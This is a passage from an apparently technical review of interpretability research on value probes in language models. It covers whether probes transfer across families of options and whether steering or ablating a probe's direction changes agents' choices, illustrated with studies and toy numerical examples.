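| The families have separate heuristics | None of these |

When researchers add training families, they should keep the total number of options fixed and still keep the test family out of training. When Gilg and colleagues did the equivalent with prompted personas, average transfer rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, likewise found that more varied training data helped truth probes more than a larger amount of it. Such a gain suggests that the probe now relies more on something the families share, although adding families also makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the test family. Researchers could check for this by removing the most similar families from training.

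Refitting level and unit means keeping the old probe and using a few labelled options from the new family to find the m and c in

new score = m × old score + c.

Fitting only two numbers can't teach the probe a new rule. It can correct comparisons with other families, and a negative m can reverse a backwards ranking. On Vicidomini's negated facts, it would change 7.9 per cent to 92.1 per cent. For the sadist, it would at best change −0.10 to 0.10, so a change of zero, unit or sign does not explain that failure.

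A nonlinear probe helps if the value depends on a combination of entries. Suppose a network stored only the negation-dependent entry, 2 or −2, and a marker that is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The product of the two entries is positive for every true statement and negative for every false one, but no linear probe can compute it. A small neural network can if its training data include negations. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had three hidden layers but still failed because their training data lacked negations. A nonlinear probe must also pass on a family it was not trained on, since it can fit a separate heuristic for each training family.

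Realignment suits cases where the same text can go through both systems, as with the assistant and the sadist. Researchers would run several thousand neutral passages through both models and find the rotation R that best maps the sadist's activations onto the assistant's. They would then apply the assistant's probe to the sadist's rotated activation Rx instead of the original x. The passages must exclude the tasks, because a rotation fitted on those could turn the sadist's activation for each task into the assistant's, and the probe's output would reflect the assistant's preferences rather than the sadist's. Two families of options inside one network are harder to realign, because a maths problem has no counterpart among the stories.

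Running this experiment on the sadist would take little extra work, since the probes and utilities already exist. If realignment raised the correlation from −0.10 to near 0.71, the sadist would very probably be using the assistant's scale in a new position.

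## Does a network that carries a shared scale use it to choose?

A value probe that transfers to every new family shows at most that the network's activations contain a shared scale, which the network may not use to choose. A car's speedometer matches its speed on every road, but moving the needle doesn't make the car go faster. Similarly, a language model might represent how much an assistant would like each task, while separate rules determine which task it does. If the scale and the rules usually agree, the probe will predict the model's choices even though the scale has no effect on them.

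Interventions can distinguish these cases. Steering adds the probe's direction to test whether that is enough to change a choice, and ablation removes the direction to test whether the choice depends on it.

### Agents that pick the worse action

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for value in three language models acting as agents. In an environment called Grid, the agent walks to a goal on a board of 25 squares. It sees only the neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. A move is better if it leaves a shorter path to the goal, counting unseen squares as free. In WebShop, the agent clicks on products to fulfil a shopping request. A click's value is the average final reward when the model continues from there, estimated from 40 runs. The probes all read activations from before the model began its answer.

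The table shows how often the probe and the agent picked the better action:

| Environment and model | Probe right | Agent right | Probe right, agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 41.4% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 62.3% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 64.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 48.7% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 55.2% | 39.8% |
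| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 80.2% | 49.9% | 39.8% |

In Grid the probe is almost never wrong, so the last column nearly equals the agent's error rate. WebShop is more informative. If the probe's accuracy were unrelated to the agent's, we would expect the probe to be right and the agent wrong in 43, 37 and 40 per cent of decisions. The actual figures are 44, 40 and 40. The agents were hardly more likely, if at all, to click on the better product when the probe identified it.

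The way the researchers selected decisions may explain part of this. They sampled 48 actions from the model on each page and kept only pages where it clicked on at least two different products. This excluded pages where the model always clicked on the same product, and its choices on those pages may well have followed value.

The researchers also trained the probes on each action's true value rather than on the model's preferences, so a probe could have combined facts about the board into a value that the model never computed. Those facts were available, since other linear probes recovered the whole known map correctly in 72 to 80 per cent of cases. Still, the value probe ranked moves correctly even where the agent had to go around an obstacle, so it was not just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

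Luo and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each environment and do not report testing either probe in the other environment. The Grid probe uses the activations at the last position in the prompt to give four scores, one for each direction of movement. The WebShop probe compares the activations at two product names. The results are therefore evidence about whether a network uses value, but not about whether moves and products share a scale.

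### Reading a value and changing it

When Luo and colleagues steered the agents along the probe's direction, their choices barely changed. An edit called Natural Value Transport worked better. A probe predicts value from activations, whereas this method predicts how activations change when value changes:

change in activations ≈ B × change in value

where training finds the matrix B. For Grid, the researchers marked a square as free in one prompt and blocked in another, then compared the activations. For WebShop, they compared the activations for two products on the same page. Adding the predicted changes shifted the agents' preferences towards the action that the probe scored higher, most consistently in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not.

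A made-up shopping network shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose a product with value v and prominence p (how much it stands out on the page) has the activation (v + p, p). A later layer adds the two entries and picks the product with the larger sum, v + 2p. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the prominence and recovers v exactly.

| Product | Activation | Probe score | Sum that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
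| Good but plain (v = 3, p = 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Poor but prominent (v = 1, p = 2) | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |

The network picks the poor product, although the probe ranks the two correctly. Steering along the probe's direction doesn't change the choice, because adding (1, −1) to the good product's activation any number of times leaves its sum at 3. But raising the product's value by 1 adds (1, 0) to its activation, and after three such steps the sum is 6 and the network picks the good product. So value influences this network's choices, even though it chooses badly and steering has no effect.

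Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar split in three real models. They tested a range of directions, from one designed to separate two classes of text to the difference between the classes' average activations. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that worked best for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the one that worked best for probing. The concepts were truth and sentiment, so value might behave differently.

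The comparison by Luo and colleagues makes the split look somewhat larger than it is. In WebShop, their main probe edit was smaller than the Natural Value Transport edit because it kept only the part along the probe's direction. Probe edits of the same size as the full Natural Value Transport edit worked at some layers. Marking a square as blocked also changes more than value, so the Grid edits may work by making the network represent a wall. Even so, using the probe to identify the better action and the edits to promote it improved results for all three models in both environments. Qwen2.5-32B's average WebShop reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

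Other researchers have found directions that are easy to read but hard to steer with. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found one in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes unrealized gains and losses from realized ones. It still distinguished them on new prompts, but steering the model along it either way left the median wager unchanged.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used activations from late in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning to predict how committed the model was to its next move in a grid world. Steering those activations produced the intended move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 positions with those from another decision redirected the model in only 20.8 per cent of cases. Even when the model was at least 95 per cent committed to one move, adding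 a sentence that endorsed its second choice changed its preference in 62.5 per cent of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that their failed edits don't show that the information is unused. The network could still draw on the rest of its reasoning, which the edits left intact.

### Steering Gemma's choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues had much more success steering Gemma's choices. They put two tasks in the prompt, then added their probe's direction to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's. At layer 23, an edit of 6 per cent of the activations' average length made Gemma pick the task with the added direction about 99 per cent of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1 per cent. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign, and a random direction had no effect. Steering even made the evil persona choose benign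 tasks. The researchers chose the 6 per cent edit after looking at the results, so the exact 99 and 1 per cent figures are exploratory.

When the researchers steered only one of two benign tasks, nearly all the effect came from lowering that task's value. This fits less well with a simple scale, because if Gemma chose by the difference between two values, raising one task's value should favor that task as much as lowering the other's. The researchers suggest that ordinary tasks are already near the top of the scale.

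The same method failed on Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted utilities better on Qwen (correlation 0.946) than at Gemma's steering layer (0.874), but steering changed the probability of a choice by at most 0.06 on Qwen, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. The researchers note that Qwen sends each input through only some of its components, a design known to weaken steering.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers steered at the wrong layers. On Gemma, steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26, which lie 27 to 42 per cent of the way through the network. The Qwen pilot, which used only ten pairs of tasks, skipped that range, testing layers at 25, 50, 58, 69, 79 and 90 per cent. The researchers also tried steering up to 40 times as strong, but only at the layer 79 per cent of the way through, a depth at which steering has little effect on Gemma either.

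### Removing the direction

Ablation gave the opposite result on Gemma. Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the activations at every position in the text, and Gemma's most common choice stayed the same in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction had a larger effect, leaving 75 to 96 per cent of choices the same. The researchers suggest that other directions may carry enough information for the choice, or that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations to matter. But removing a single random direction did change choices, which counts against the second explanation.

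Changing a network's activity along a direction can change its choice even when the network doesn't need that direction to choose. Suppose a network stores value three times, as (v, v, v), and picks the option with the larger sum. A story worth 3 has a sum of 9 and a maths problem worth 2 has a sum of 6, so the network picks the story. Adding 4 to the maths problem's first entry raises its sum to 10, so the network picks the maths problem instead. Removing the first entry from both original options leaves sums of 6 and 4, so the network still picks the story.

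If Gemma works like this, ablation should still make its choices less decisive. Suppose it picks the story 79 per cent of the time. If ablation removed a third of the difference in value and left the noise unchanged, that figure would fall to 70 per cent, and the story would still be the most common choice. The researchers could detect this by comparing choice probabilities with and without ablation.

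The remaining copies may not form a shared scale, though, because after Gilg and colleagues deleted the direction, newly trained probes worked well only on the topics they were trained on. Gemma may therefore be able to choose using a separate code for each topic, as long as the codes have compatible units. In that case, the shared direction would affect choices when researchers manipulate it but contribute little to ordinary choices.

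In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in Gemma-2-9B. The model had to pick a number to earn points, with either pleasure attached to 2 or pain attached to 3. Before any edit, its preference for 2 over 3 was equivalent to choosing 2 about 78 per cent of the time. Very strong steering along a pleasure–pain direction moved this to 90 or 42 per cent, depending on the sign, while ablating it lowered the figure only to 75. Ablation can have larger effects elsewhere: *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a truth probe's direction changed a model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements.

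Gilg and colleagues also traced what happens after the layers where steering works. They replaced the activation at the marker that closes the user's message with the one from a prompt listing the same tasks in reverse order. Replacing it at a single layer from 28 to 34 flipped more than half of Gemma's choices, but doing so at layers up to 24 or from 35 on flipped almost none. In a smaller experiment, they replaced it at all layers, which flipped 84 per cent of choices with the same tasks and 31 per cent when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. The marker therefore seems to encode a decision partly as a position in the list and partly as a particular task. This fits a sequence in which Gemma evaluates the tasks first and stores its choice at the marker a few layers later.

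Williams considers the steering results the strongest evidence so far for something close to a mechanistic decision-phase currency, but has two reservations. The ablation result suggests that the direction is at most part of the mechanism, and steering failed on Qwen. The Qwen failure is less serious because the pilot covered so little of that model.

### A causal transfer test

The steering experiment on Gemma did not test transfer, because the probe was trained on all 14 topics. For a causal transfer test, researchers would learn a direction from one family and use it to change choices between options from two other families. If the scale is shared, the size of these changes should be predictable, because the units are the same for every family.

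For example, researchers could subtract the average activation for disliked stories from the average for liked ones. Using choices between two stories, they would measure how much a given strength of steering along this direction raises an option's fitted utility, and call the increase k. Steering a maths problem by the same amount should then give

P(maths over coding) = Φ((μ_maths + k − μ_coding) / √(σ_maths² + σ_coding²)).

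Suppose the maths problem has a utility of 0.2, the coding task has a utility of 1.0, and the denominator is 1. Without steering, the network picks the maths problem Φ(−0.8), or 21 per cent, of the time. If steering the maths problem raises its utility by k = 1.2, the rate should rise to Φ(0.4), or 66 per cent. An increase of 0.8 should raise the rate to 50 per cent. Steering both tasks equally should leave the rate at 21 per cent, unless the direction has different units in the two families.

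A direction that merely made a task stand out could also pass this test, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every such explanation. Researchers could therefore ask the network which task it would rather skip. Raising a task's value should make the network skip it less often, whereas making it stand out should make the network name it more often, whichever question it is asked. The table assumes that standing out affects the network's answers as strongly as the added value does.

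| What the direction from stories does | Effect between two stories | Picks the maths problem | Skips the maths problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds value on a shared scale | Yes | 66% | 34% |
| Adds value to stories only | Yes | 21% | 79% |
| Tracks value but plays no part in choices | No | 21% | 79% |
| Makes a task stand out | Yes | 66% | 98% |

The steering must be weak enough to leave the choice uncertain. At the strength that moved Gemma from 1 to 99 per cent, almost any value of k would fit.

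A direction from a single family may also be too narrow to work. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested ways to steer which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of eight tests. Researchers could also average directions from several families, leaving out maths and coding.
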